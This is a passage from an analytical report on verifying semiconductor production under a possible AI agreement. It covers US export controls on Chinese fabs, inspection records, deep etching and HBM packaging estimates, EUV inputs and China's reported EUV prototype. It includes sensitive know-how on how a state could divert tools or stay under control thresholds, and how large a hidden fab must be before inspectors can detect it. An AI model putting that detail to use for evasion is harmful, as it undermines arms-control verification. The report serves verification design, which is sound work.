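A verifier could still have used these data at the time to detect that a fab was being built. A young company whose equipment orders go from nothing to large in a year is building a fab, whatever it says the fab is for. Toolmakers' sales by customer would show this within a quarter or two, but not what the fab makes.

Washington has since tried to extend listings automatically through the Affiliate Rule of September 2025, which applies the restrictions on a listed company to any company it owns at least half of. The rule reaches sister companies only if their parent is listed. It would not have linked PXW to PST, because neither owns the other and their common parent, a city investment company, is not listed. Commerce suspended the rule for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China.

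In *Protecting the Foundation*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, former White House official McGuire (2025) named fabs that were still unlisted. They included Jing Peng Hi-Tech, which is probably Pengjin, and new SMIC plants in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin. SMIC presents those plants as 28 nm projects, but McGuire wrote that evidence suggested work on much finer chips. He did not say what the evidence was. He also named Hua Hong's contract chipmaking business, five months before the government stopped shipments to it.

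It has been easier to penalise companies for selling a machine unlawfully than for how it is used later. Applied Materials, another US toolmaker, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments of ion implanters to SMIC through South Korea. Investigators could establish those shipments from shipping records, but they would need records from inside the fab to prove that a legally delivered machine had processed wafers from a neighbouring fab.

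### Country-wide limits or narrow lists

One response is to stop distinguishing between Chinese fabs. Patel and colleagues call them fungible, meaning that a machine delivered to one might as well have gone to any other. McGuire would ban exports to all of China of any tool that can process 300 mm wafers, and the House Select Committee made a similar recommendation. Patel and colleagues would instead tighten the rules for restricted companies and update the Entity List monthly, with checks on neighboring sites, but let Western firms keep competing in simpler tools. They also want regular end-use checks, which seems at odds with their view that nobody can control end use once equipment is in the country.

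The best evidence for this position is that controls on individual buyers have repeatedly failed to keep up with them. Listed companies can also still get many tools under licence. According to the committee, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to export to SMIC and its restricted affiliates between 2021 and 2024. The government approved 110 and refused 22, with the rest pending or returned. Most of the approved tools were probably for mature chips, but the equipment beside the wafer bridge was supposedly for mature chips too. McGuire adds that allied engineers still work on site at SMIC and Huawei facilities that US companies may not service.

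None of this shows that machines or wafers have moved between the paired fabs. The case for treating the fabs as interchangeable depends on who should bear the risk of not knowing whether they have. That may be a reasonable basis for an export ban, which needs no proof against any one factory, but it would be a weak basis for accusing a state of breaking a treaty.

A ban on new exports would also come too late to deny China a fab of the reference size. The reference fab needs about three DUV machines, and Chinese fabs already have at least 340, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023, according to one estimate in Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. A ban could still limit how large China's AI chip industry becomes, which is what most supporters of a ban want. ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, an interview with the think-tank founder Nick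 Brown, warns that China could approach or match the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade if it keeps importing about 90 immersion scanners a year.

The opposing view is that mature-chip demand is real and that controls should stay narrow. The demand is hard to deny. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to Hindustan Times, and could not expand that production without new DUV machines. McGuire reports that almost 60 per cent of the mature-chip fabs that opened worldwide between 2023 and 2025 were in China. He does not dispute this demand, but wants to slow mature-chip production as well because he fears China will dominate it.

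The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) told the US government that controls should be narrow, that key supplier countries should adopt them jointly, and that officials should review whether past controls had worked. About three-quarters of the US chip industry's revenue comes from abroad, and the association fears that broad rules will push customers towards foreign suppliers. This argument is about the cost of controls and does not show that a narrow list can stop diversion on a shared site.

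Toolmakers have a lot of revenue to lose in China, which provided 44 per cent of revenue at Japan's Tokyo Electron in 2024 and 36 per cent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025). Yet China's share of ASML's revenue fell to 29.1 per cent in 2025, and the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026, according to Zhang (2026) in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*. ASML had a record quarter in the same year. Toolmakers have also told investors that demand would move elsewhere. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said that other countries would build the fabs if China were shut out, and that ASML's outlook for 2030 would hardly change. But the AI boom has supported recent sales, and toolmakers might not replace Chinese customers so quickly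 in a weaker market.

Supporters of narrow controls can also argue that existing controls have worked. IFP, a Washington think tank that favours stricter rules, credits them with a 50- to 100-fold US lead over China in producing AI computing power. According to industry estimates reported by Hindustan Times, only about 40 per cent of the advanced chips SMIC makes on older machines are usable, half the usual rate. A tighter ban might also speed up Chinese toolmaking. Local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the brokerage Bernstein. The House Select Committee replies that China was already pursuing self-sufficiency as fast as it could.

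For an AI agreement, the weakest part of the narrow position is that it relies on the buyer's declared use. If the reports about Hua Hong are right, a 28/22 nm plant began 7 nm work while it could still buy US tools. Inspectors checking the machines on arrival would have found nothing wrong, because the plant changed their use later.

The MATCH Act, the bill to align allied export controls, combines the two approaches. It would restrict immersion equipment throughout China, but the Senate version described by Zhang would restrict servicing only at designated facilities, so an engineer could still repair a machine in an undesignated building joined to a designated one. The bill allows 150 days for negotiations with allies, with a possible 90-day extension, before the United States would have to act alone. China may punish companies that comply with the restrictions, according to IO+'s *ASML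 caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), which reports new decrees against breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions. In early December, Congress had not yet decided whether to attach the Act to the annual defence bill.

### What inspectors could settle on site

Inspectors under an agreement could look inside the buildings, so they would not have to either trust a declaration or assume the worst. They should treat any buildings that share a track, pipes or a loading dock as one site, even if the buildings carry different company names. The table lists the records that inspectors could then use to tell the two fabs apart.

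| Question | What purchase data show | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Do wafers cross between the buildings? | Nothing | The track's log, checked against the inspectors' own reader on the bridge |
| Has a machine moved? | Its buyer and delivery address | A serial-number count in both buildings on the same day |
| Whose wafers did a machine process? | The buyer's declared product | The machine's log of wafer identifiers and times |
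| Which building used a gas or acid? | Deliveries to the site | Meters on each building's branch pipes, and cylinder numbers |
| What is the mature line making? | The declared product | A wafer from the line, cut and examined under a microscope |

The simplest measure for a wafer bridge is to close it and put a tamper-evident seal on the door. If the owner has a legitimate reason to keep it open, such as a shared inspection machine, a reader could record every box that crosses. Inspectors could then open a few boxes and compare the identifiers engraved on the wafers with the declared product.

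Inspectors would miss a lot if they relied on visits alone. If a machine in the mature building spends a tenth of its time on hidden wafers, an inspector who arrives unannounced has a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. Raising the chance of seeing at least one to 95 per cent would take 29 independent visits. A complete log covers all the time between visits, so inspectors need to read it only occasionally.

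The host state could falsify the log, so inspectors would need something to compare it with. Etching machines record how many hours their plasma has run, and scanner lasers count their pulses, because both numbers determine when parts need replacing. If the plasma ran for 600 hours and the logged wafers account for only 500, some wafers are missing from the log. The supplier's records of replacement parts would be harder for the fab to alter.

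Patel and colleagues write that all advanced fab equipment already reports some data to the manufacturer's support staff, but that Chinese national security law prevents US companies from passing it to foreign parties. An agreement would have to create an exception, which could be narrow. Inspectors would need only the machine's number, each wafer's identifier and the time, and not the recipe, which chipmakers most want to protect.

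Inspectors could also test a site like Pengjin's for gallium contamination. Gallium changes how silicon conducts, so chipmakers keep gallium nitride work away from their logic wafers. An etching chamber that had supposedly processed gallium nitride for a year should contain traces of gallium, which inspectors could detect by wiping the walls and having the sample analysed. A clean result would not prove diversion, since the owner might have replaced the chamber's lining, but the machine's parts records should show any replacement.

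Outsiders can do much less without access. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies use satellite images, infrared sensing and supply-chain accounting to find foreign computing capacity. Similar methods might detect a new fab or heat from a previously idle building, but they could not show which of two neighbouring fabs that were both operating had used a particular machine.

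## MEMS, deep etching and wafer bonding

MEMS plants have machines for two of the later steps in building an AI accelerator, etching deep holes in silicon and bonding pieces of silicon together. They could not help an advanced fab print transistors, so they could provide cover mainly for memory stacks and packaging.

### Cutting straight down

An accelerometer contains a tiny block of silicon on springs. When a phone speeds up, the block lags, and a circuit measures the change in the gap between the block's comb-like fingers and fixed ones. To make the accelerometer, the manufacturer starts with a layer of silicon on a layer of oxide, prints the outline of the block and etches down to the oxide. Hydrogen fluoride vapour then removes the oxide under the block so that the block can move. Finally, the manufacturer bonds a second wafer on top as a lid.

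The etch has to cut narrow trenches with vertical walls. Older methods used a bath of potassium hydroxide, which restricted the shapes a designer could choose, according to Laermer and Urban (2010), in *Bosch-DRIE Shaping MEMS*. The German company Bosch developed a better method in the early 1990s, as Fraunhofer ISIT's *Deep Reactive Ion Etch (DRIE)* recounts. Fluorine atoms attack silicon in every direction, so a simple fluorine plasma would also eat sideways under the mask. The Bosch process protects the walls by repeating three steps, which the toolmaker SPTS describes in SPTS's *Introduction to Silicon DRIE Processing*:

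1. A plasma of octafluorocyclobutane (C4F8) coats the walls and floor of the trench with a thin film similar to Teflon.
2. An electric field pulls ions straight down, and they strip the film from the floor but leave most of it on the walls.
3. A plasma of sulphur hexafluoride (SF6) releases fluorine, which removes the bare silicon at the bottom.

The steps last five, two and six seconds in a standard recipe from UCSB Nanofab, a university cleanroom in California. The recipe etches 1 to 2.5 µm a minute, so each cycle deepens the trench by 0.2 to 0.5 µm and leaves a small scallop in the wall. Faster machines exceed 10 µm a minute and can cut through a wafer thinned to 300 µm, according to Kiel University's *Important MEMS Processes*.

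Bosch advertises trenches as narrow as 400 nm in *DRIE (Deep reactive Ion etching)*. The fins of a 7 nm-class transistor are about 30 nm apart, so this process is far too coarse to make them.

### The same holes in memory and interposers

A through-silicon via is a copper-filled hole that carries power or signals through a chip. The manufacturer etches the hole partway into the wafer, lines it with an insulator and fills it with copper. It then glues the wafer to a rigid carrier and grinds away the back until the copper shows. *The Bosch Process*, by the toolmaker Samco, gives an example that is 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep.

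High-bandwidth memory (HBM) depends on these vias. Each stack has several memory dies on top of a base die, connected by thousands of vias. The stacks usually sit beside the processor on an interposer, a piece of silicon with fine wiring on top and vias leading down to the package. Memory makers produce the stacks, and a packaging plant later joins them to the processor. HBM accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*.

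The overlap in bonding is smaller. MEMS makers bond whole wafers, while HBM makers generally stack one tested die at a time, often with a thermocompression bonder, which joins dies with heat and pressure. Testing first matters because each added die raises the chance that a stack contains a bad one. If a maker bonded eight whole wafers, each with 80 per cent working dies, only 17 per cent of the stacks would have eight good dies. A MEMS maker's wafer bonder is therefore the wrong machine for stacking HBM by the usual method, though similar machines attach wafers to carriers before grinding.

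### Packaging the reference fab's output

The reference fab's yearly output of 7 nm processors would need 6 to 12 million HBM stacks, assuming eight for each two-die accelerator like the Ascend 910C. A 300 mm wafer holds about 580 dies of 110 mm², of which perhaps 400 would survive testing and assembly. If each stack has eight memory dies and a base die, all of that size, the stacks would take 135,000 to 270,000 wafers a year, two to four times as many wafers as the processors need. If each processor die and its four stacks share a 1,250 mm² interposer, the interposers would take another 38,000 to 76,000 wafers.

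The table gives the estimated number of machines needed if they run 60 per cent of the time. The etch times are based on an assumed rate of 7 µm a minute, vias 50 µm deep in memory and 100 µm deep in interposers, and about three minutes for handling. The bonding speeds are also assumptions, and halving any speed would double the number of machines.

| Task | Yearly work | Time for each | Equipment needed |
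|---|---|---|---|
| Etch vias in memory and base wafers | 135,000–270,000 wafers | 10 minutes | 4.3–8.6 chambers |
| Etch vias in interposers | 38,000–76,000 wafers | 17 minutes | 2.0–4.1 chambers |
| Attach wafers to carriers | 173,000–346,000 wafers | 6 minutes | 3.3–6.6 wafer bonders |
| Stack memory dies | 48–96 million placements | 10 seconds | 25–51 bonding heads |
| Place processors and stacks on interposers | 7–14 million placements | 10 seconds | 4–8 bonding heads |

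The etching would take 7 to 13 chambers, or two to four machines with four chambers each. The die bonders would be a larger purchase, at roughly 30 to 60 heads, and MEMS makers have little use for them.

A stockpile would reduce these needs. China's reported stockpile of 7 million Samsung stacks would last the reference fab about a year at the lower production figure. While the stockpile lasted, the fab would need deep etching only for the interposers, and one or two machines could do that work. The fab could also avoid vias in the interposer by using a package with wiring in thin plastic layers, with some loss of performance or yield.

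### How much MEMS could hide

Yole Group's *Status of the MEMS Industry 2026* estimates that the industry processed 3.4 million wafers in 2025 and will process 4.1 million in 2031. Nearly half of production is in North America and Europe. Greater China, which normally includes Taiwan, processed only 338,000 wafers in 2024, according to Yole figures in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *Greater China MEMS Industry On the Rise*.

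This background is small compared with the 173,000 to 346,000 wafers that would need vias. With a 2 per cent error in the Greater China total, the smallest detectable diversion would be about 22,000 wafers a year. The packaging operation would use 8 to 16 times that many, and inspectors could detect even 173,000 wafers if the error in the total were 15 per cent. The same memory wafers would be almost impossible to detect among all 300 mm wafers in China, so memory stacking is easier to detect at the via etch than in the wafer account.

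Estimates of the number of etching machines support the same conclusion. If each MEMS wafer spends half an hour in deep etching, Greater China's 338,000 wafers would need about 32 chambers. Yole expects production there to reach 438,000 wafers by 2030, which would require adding fewer than two chambers a year. If a machine lasts 15 years, replacements would require about two more a year. The reference fab's 7 to 13 chambers would therefore equal roughly two to four years of purchases by the region's whole MEMS industry.

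A state could also use the MEMS chambers it already has. Running all 32 for 80 per cent of the time instead of 60 would add as much capacity as 11 more chambers, about what the reference fab needs. Sensor production would not fall, and no machine would be missing from an inventory. But most of the chambers are probably too small for that fab's wafers.

Declared memory production also offers little cover for the vias. CXMT's expected 2026 output of 2 million HBM stacks would take about 45,000 wafers by the same arithmetic. Other packaging firms and some image-sensor makers also etch vias, so an inspector would need toolmakers' sales by customer to estimate the full background of via etching.

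The etching gases would reveal very little. At one litre a minute for ten minutes, a wafer would use about 60 grams of SF6, and the whole operation would need 10 to 21 tonnes a year. Power companies around the world buy thousands of tonnes of it to insulate high-voltage switchgear.

### Wafer diameter as a test

Most MEMS lines use 150 or 200 mm wafers, while AI processors and memory are made on 300 mm wafers. A machine built for 200 mm wafers can't process 300 mm ones because its chamber, robots and wafer carriers are too small. Some machines can take either size if parts are swapped, so inspectors would have to check which sizes a machine can hold as well as which size it is running.

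MEMS makers have only a weak economic reason to move to 300 mm wafers. Yole Group counted 33 billion devices in 2025, or nearly 10,000 for each of the 3.4 million wafers used. If those wafers had all been 200 mm across, 1.5 million 300 mm wafers would have had the same total area. A single 300 mm fab starting 50,000 wafers a month could supply about 40 per cent of that in a year. Such a fab would be hard to fill because each MEMS product typically needs its own manufacturing process. A large 300 mm order from a MEMS maker would therefore need a convincing list of products and customers to support it.

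In 2025, shipments of wafers smaller than 200 mm declined sharply while 300 mm shipments grew, according to TechInsights' *Silicon Wafer 300mm Drives Long-Term Growth* (2026). These figures cover the whole chip industry, so they don't show how many MEMS lines have converted to larger wafers. SEMI's *MEMS & Sensors Fab Report* would be a better baseline for inspectors because it tracks the wafer size and conversions of individual fabs and separates MEMS from image sensors. It costs non-members $6,200.

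Image sensors are the main exception, because the largest makers use 300 mm wafers and commonly bond a wafer of light-sensitive pixels to a wafer of circuits. Some flash memory makers, including China's YMTC, similarly bond their memory cells to separate circuits. An order for 300 mm wafer bonders could come from either industry, so it would be weak evidence of AI chip packaging.

The test is also less reliable for interposers than for memory. An interposer needs no transistors and has fairly coarse wiring, so a 200 mm MEMS line with suitable lithography could make it. About 12 interposers would fit on each 200 mm wafer, compared with about 38 on a 300 mm one, so supplying the reference fab would take 115,000 to 230,000 of the smaller wafers a year, between a third and two-thirds of Greater China's MEMS output. Inspectors who looked only for 300 mm machines would miss such a line, but they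 could notice the drop in sensor production.

### How export rules treat the tools

US controls of December 2024 extended the list of tools restricted for all of China to equipment for HBM and advanced packaging, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The text in the Federal Register (2024) covers etchers designed for through-silicon vias if they meet all three of these limits:

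- They etch silicon faster than 7 µm a minute.
- The depth varies by no more than 2 per cent across the wafer.
- The hole can be at least ten times as deep as it is wide.

A second entry covers etchers that expose the copper from the back after grinding.

The limits are based on performance and do not mention memory. A good MEMS etcher can easily exceed two of them, since Kiel University reports etch speeds above 10 µm a minute and Bosch etches 3 µm openings to a depth of 100 µm. Whether the rule covers such a machine therefore depends on depth control and on the word "designed", which is open to argument when the machine is sold for sensors. Elsewhere the rule separates tools by wafer diameter, for example by exempting some etchers for wafers smaller than 300 mm, but it sets no diameter limit for via etchers.

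A slower machine could fall outside the entry and still be used to package AI chips. At half the threshold speed, the reference fab would need 12 to 23 chambers (three to six machines) instead of 7 to 13. Many ordinary etchers fall into a less strictly controlled category, for which sales to China generally need no licence unless the buyer or intended use is restricted. Chinese toolmakers also sell deep etchers, and no foreign licensing office would see those sales.

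Bonders received less attention in the December 2024 rule, which placed some die bonders in the lighter category and gave wafer bonders no entry of their own in the stricter ones. A supplier may stop selling bonders despite the lighter controls. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Rumored to Halt TC Bonder Exports to China* (2025) relayed an unconfirmed report that Hanmi, a South Korean toolmaker, had told Chinese customers it would halt shipments of thermocompression bonders.

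The rule identifies memory more directly, by the product itself. It expanded the definition of advanced memory chips to include those storing more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint. Stacking dies adds storage without enlarging the footprint, so a manufacturer can cross the limit with relatively old memory cells. The rule also restricts HBM itself, which it defines as memory that transfers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded that limit.

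One exception to the HBM controls works like an input account. US and allied companies may send less capable stacks to packaging plants in China, but if the plant belongs to a company from outside the US and allied countries, the packaged chips must come back to the exporter, which counts the stacks inside them. If the discrepancy exceeds 1 per cent, the exporter may not return the chips to their designer or make further shipments until it has resolved the discrepancy, and it must report an unresolved discrepancy to the US government within 60 days. Up to 1,000 stacks could disappear from a shipment of 100,000 without triggering these duties, enough for 125 accelerators with eight stacks each.

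Under US rules that took effect in November 2026, packaging companies also need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if the designer is not on an approved or authorized list (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). This requirement could expose a hidden fab that sent its chips to a packaging company complying with US law. A state that packaged the chips at home would have to acquire the etchers and die bonders, and an agreement could require it to register both by serial number, whatever their speed or stated purpose.

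## Inputs that few other industries buy

Inspectors could learn far more from purchases of an input that only leading-edge fabs bought than from purchases of silane or hydrofluoric acid. The most likely candidates are machines and materials that chipmakers have adopted in the last few generations. Makers of displays, solar cells and MEMS buy hardly any of these, but makers of advanced memory and phone processors usually buy them. A fab can also often avoid them by choosing a different process.

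### EUV scanners and their parts

Only ASML sells EUV scanners, and the buyers are chipmakers and a few research centres. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* records 48 EUV sales in 2025, including four of a newer "high-NA" type, which has a larger aperture and can print finer lines. ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at about 65 standard machines and planned to increase it by 30 per cent for 2027.

Memory makers accounted for about a third of ASML's machine sales by value in 2025, and 46 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. These figures cover every kind of scanner, so memory's share of EUV sales may differ. That share is likely to grow, since Samsung plans to use high-NA machines for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, in 2028 and for logic only later (DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026)).

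A hidden fab that used EUV would need very few scanners. Analysts commonly estimate that TSMC's 5 nm process uses about 14 EUV exposures per wafer, which would be 70,000 a month for the reference fab. ASML's current standard model can print 230 wafers an hour. Running around the clock at 60 per cent of that rate, it would make about 100,000 exposures a month, so one scanner would be enough.

Inspectors would then be looking for one missing machine out of more than 300. With random checks, they would have to examine 95 per cent of the machines for a 95 per cent chance of noticing that one was missing. ASML's delivery and service records would be much more useful.

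Some parts, such as the mirrors in an EUV scanner, are nearly as revealing as the whole machine. The scanner uses curved mirrors to carry light to the wafer because glass lenses would absorb it. The mirrors have dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon. Synchrotron laboratories and builders of solar telescopes also buy mirrors of this kind, but a set of large projection mirrors accurate enough for chips has no other obvious use. A vacuum pump or a wafer stage, by contrast, could have come from many other machines.

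### EUV resist, masks and pellicles

At 1.5 ml per coat and 14 coats per wafer, the reference fab would use about 1,260 litres of EUV resist a year. If 314 scanners worldwide each make 75,000 exposures a month, the fab would add 0.3 per cent to world demand. To detect it, inspectors would need an account of world resist use accurate to 0.09 per cent, and an error of 2 per cent would hide 22 such fabs. The chance of detection also depends on the country, and Taiwan and South Korea would offer good cover because they have most of the EUV fabs.

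China has no declared EUV fab, so its only ordinary demand for EUV resist comes from research. If its laboratories use 100 litres a year, and that estimate has an error of 50 per cent, the smallest detectable diversion would still be only 165 litres, about an eighth of what the reference fab needs. Japan licensed exports of the resist during its 2019 dispute with Korea, so records of this kind are possible. A state could try to make its own resist, and could use a less sensitive one if it accepted slower exposures.

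An EUV mask is also a mirror. It starts as a blank, a glass plate about 15 cm square that hardly expands when it warms up and is coated with the same kind of layers as the scanner's mirrors. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, supply nearly all of these blanks. No panel, solar or MEMS maker has a use for them.

The number of mask blanks a fab needs depends on how many designs it makes, and hardly at all on how many wafers it starts. One AI processor design would need about 14 EUV masks, or perhaps 40 blanks including rejects and spares, which would fit in the back of a car. Accounting for blanks by percentage would miss a diversion that small, but two suppliers could number every blank and report who received it.

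A pellicle is a thin transparent membrane stretched in front of a mask so that dust lands on the membrane and stays out of focus. EUV pellicles must be extremely thin or they absorb too much light, and few companies make them. A fab can do without them if it inspects its masks often, as some fabs did in the early years of EUV production.

Going without an EUV pellicle is riskier for AI chips than for phone chips. A scanner exposes at most 858 mm² (26 by 33 mm) at a time. That area holds several phone processors, and a speck on the mask would spoil one of them in each exposure. Only one H100-sized die fits in the same area, so the speck could ruin every die on the wafer. A purchase of EUV pellicles is good evidence of EUV chipmaking, but a hidden fab willing to lose some wafers might never buy one.

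### Precursors for newer films

A precursor is a compound that a deposition machine turns into a film. Fabs use very little of some precursors. The insulator under a transistor's gate contains about 2 nm of hafnium oxide, and a film that thick across a 300 mm wafer weighs 1.4 milligrams. Even if the machine wasted 95 per cent of the precursor, the reference fab would need only two or three kilograms a year.

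A small order for the hafnium precursor is hard to spot because other chipmakers buy it too. Many 28 nm fabs put hafnium oxide in their gates, and DRAM makers use hafnium and zirconium oxides in the tiny capacitors that store data, whose folded surfaces have many times the area of the wafer. Nuclear reactors also use the metals, hafnium in control rods and zirconium in fuel cladding. An unexplained order for either metal's precursor would be very weak evidence of AI chip production.

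Germane, a compound of germanium and hydrogen, is no better. Fabs have used it for two decades to grow silicon-germanium beside the gates of certain transistors, which squeezes the silicon and makes the transistors faster. Makers of radio chips and some thin-film solar cells also buy it. China refines more germanium than any other country, so a Chinese fab could get germane without importing it.

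The compounds of three other metals are more specific:

- Cobalt lines and caps the finest copper wires, and some chips of the 7 nm class also use it in contacts. Analysts who took apart Intel's 10 nm chips, which are about as dense as TSMC's 7 nm ones, found cobalt in both places. A fab could fall back on tungsten contacts and other linings, at some cost in speed.
- Molybdenum is beginning to replace tungsten in flash memory and in the newest logic. Panel makers also use plenty of molybdenum, but they buy it as solid metal. The precursors go mostly to memory makers.
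- Ruthenium has appeared in the wire linings of the very newest logic. Hard-disk makers and chemical companies buy most of the metal, though usually in other forms. A 7 nm fab can do without it.

So inspectors can learn more from the form in which a buyer orders a metal than from which metal it is. Customs headings that group all of a metal's compounds together would lose that information.

### Selective etches for the newest transistors

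Samsung's 3 nm process and TSMC's 2 nm process use gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds several thin sheets of silicon. To make these transistors, a fab grows alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium and cuts them into narrow strips. It then removes the silicon-germanium, leaving the silicon sheets suspended, and fills the gaps with gate materials.

The etch has to remove the silicon-germanium without removing much of the silicon. If each silicon sheet is 5 nm thick and 50 nm wide, the etch has to work inwards 25 nm from each side. If it removes silicon-germanium 100 times as fast as silicon, the sheet's edges lose at most 0.25 nm from each face. If it is only ten times as fast, they lose 2.5 nm from each face, which leaves no silicon at the edges. US export rules cover dry etchers that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

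Such an etcher is strong evidence of work on 3 nm-class or finer logic chips. The four civilian industries don't need it, although memory makers are studying similar layered structures for future DRAM. The gases it uses are much weaker evidence, since they contain the same fluorine and chlorine as other etching gases.

A fab making older transistors can avoid the machine. The reference fab's 7 nm process uses upright fins, as does the process TSMC used for the H100. *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guest post by Lin based on data from around 2021, reports that the Chinese toolmaker AMEC already supplied etchers for TSMC's 7 and 5 nm production, though not for the finest features.

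### Advanced chips and AI chips

None of these inputs shows whether a line is making AI processors or phone processors. As Lin notes, SMIC reportedly made its 7 nm chips for Huawei's phones. Finding EUV resist or a selective etcher would show only that somebody was working on advanced chips, and a state could say the chips were for phones.

Inspectors could check a claim that the fab makes phone chips against phone sales. A wafer holds about 580 phone processors of 110 mm². If half of them work, the reference fab's 60,000 wafers a year would make about 17 million. To pass off the fab's output as phone chips, the state would have to fake sales of that many phones or claim that the chips were in storage.

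Inspecting the mask is a more direct check because the mask carries the chip's pattern. A mask with a single huge die is not for a phone, though it could be for a network switch or a server processor. An inspector could measure the die without learning how its circuits work, and chip designers would resist this less than a full inspection. High-bandwidth memory in the finished package would then be more specific evidence of an AI chip.

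### The route that needs no EUV

The bigger weakness of the EUV inputs is that China doesn't use them for its 7 nm production, which relies on immersion scanners. Inspectors who searched every port and laboratory for EUV resist and mask blanks and found none would therefore learn almost nothing about a 7 nm fab.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10 per cent chance that a hidden fab exists, and a one in twenty chance that such a fab would use EUV. If they would certainly notice EUV purchases, finding none lowers their estimate only to 9.5 per cent. If every hidden fab had to use EUV, and inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing the purchases, finding none would lower the estimate to about 0.6 per cent.

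A 7 nm line without EUV still buys some inputs that a 28 nm line doesn't buy, or buys in smaller amounts. No public list of SMIC's purchases seems to exist, so the table combines general knowledge of the two generations with the earlier estimates of lithography steps.

| Input | 28 nm line | 7 nm line without EUV | Who else buys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks for one design | About 45 | More than 80 | Other advanced logic |
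| Precursors for spacer films used in patterning | Little or none | Tens of kilograms a year for the reference fab | DRAM, flash and 14 nm logic |
| Materials to form and insulate fins | None, since the transistors are flat | Every wafer | Logic from 16 nm down |
| Cobalt precursors | Little or none | Probably, in wire linings and perhaps contacts | Logic from about 20 nm down |
| Hafnium precursors | Only in some versions | Every wafer | Other logic, DRAM |
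| Electron-beam inspection | Some | Much more | Advanced memory |

The estimate for spacer precursors assumes eight films of 20 nm each, which together would leave 25 milligrams of silicon oxide on each wafer. Most of the precursor would go to waste. Memory makers buy the same compounds in much larger amounts, so purchases of them are a weak signal.

Cobalt may be the best chemical signal for this route, because memory and 28 nm fabs need little of it. If only SMIC's advanced lines used a particular cobalt precursor, inspectors could detect the reference fab by accounting for that precursor with the 2.5 per cent error calculated earlier. If other fabs bought the same amount in total, inspectors would need to reduce the error to 1.3 per cent. But it is unclear how much cobalt SMIC's process uses, and a state that expected inspectors to track cobalt could redesign the contacts to use less of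 it.

Machines are likely to be more useful here too. Each immersion scanner needs a track, a machine that coats wafers with resist and develops it. According to Lin, the Japanese companies Screen and Tokyo Electron made 96 per cent of tracks for immersion and EUV lithography. Two other Japanese companies, JEOL and NuFlare, made 91 per cent of the direct-write electron-beam tools that mask makers use. Three missing tracks would be no easier to hide than three missing scanners, but they could equally have gone to a hidden 28 nm or memory line.

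Chinese companies are developing other ways to avoid using EUV. Huawei says that its Logic Folding method shortens the paths that signals take through a chip, and it hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 (ixbt.com's *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026)). No independent test supports that target. Asia Times (2026) describes several Chinese start-ups that stack layers of AI chips. One of them finished designing such a chip in June. Stacked processors are hard to cool, but because of them even a 7 nm line's purchases may not be a reliable signature for long.

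### The Shenzhen prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV scanner, which made it less safe for inspectors to assume, as they could have for years, that any such scanner came from ASML. Potkin's *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West* describes a machine that fills most of a factory floor in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory. Former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025. It was producing EUV light but had not yet made a working chip.

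The account relies mainly on two unnamed people with knowledge of the project, and on other anonymous sources for some details. Huawei, which reportedly coordinates the work, and the Chinese government did not respond to Reuters. Recruits received identity cards in false names to keep the project secret, and one found former colleagues working there under aliases.

Potkin's sources said the builders obtained parts in several ways:

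- They salvaged components from older ASML machines and bought parts from ASML's suppliers second-hand.
- Chains of intermediary companies sometimes hid who the final buyer was.
- The prototype contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was not aware of such reports.
- About 100 recent graduates take parts from EUV and older scanners to pieces and try to reassemble them, while cameras film their desks.

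Banks regularly auction used equipment, and Reuters found older ASML lithography machines at auction in China as late as October 2025. ASML told Reuters that it had never sold an EUV system to a customer in China, so these machines were most likely deep-ultraviolet scanners. Such scanners also have wafer stages, sensors and control electronics, but no EUV mirrors. The optics were the prototype's main weakness, because the team could not obtain mirrors like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

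The government wanted the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML's first prototype dates from 2001, and the company says the first commercial chips followed in 2019. China may need less time because it can copy a design known to work, but ASML's 18-year gap suggests that a machine that can generate light is still far from producing chips.

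### What later reports add

Global Times attacked the Reuters report as a sign of Western unease but did not dispute that the prototype existed, according to Asia Times. In October 2026, the Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV equipment. He gave no date and did not mention Shenzhen, so his statement is better evidence of the general effort than of the prototype itself. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described China as having an EUV prototype that had produced no chips.

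A separate allegation is that a complete ASML machine reached China. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had been asking ASML's executives about this since April. Unnamed US officials also claimed to have information that ASML had exported related equipment, including systems for transporting EUV machines, but they would not show the evidence.

In *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Shah, Dey and Peverieri quote ASML as saying that it had shipped no EUV machine to China, nor any part "specially designed to be used in an EUV machine". This doesn't clearly answer the officials' narrower claim about transport equipment, which isn't used in the machine. It also doesn't rule out shipments of general-purpose parts, or of anything resold by someone else.

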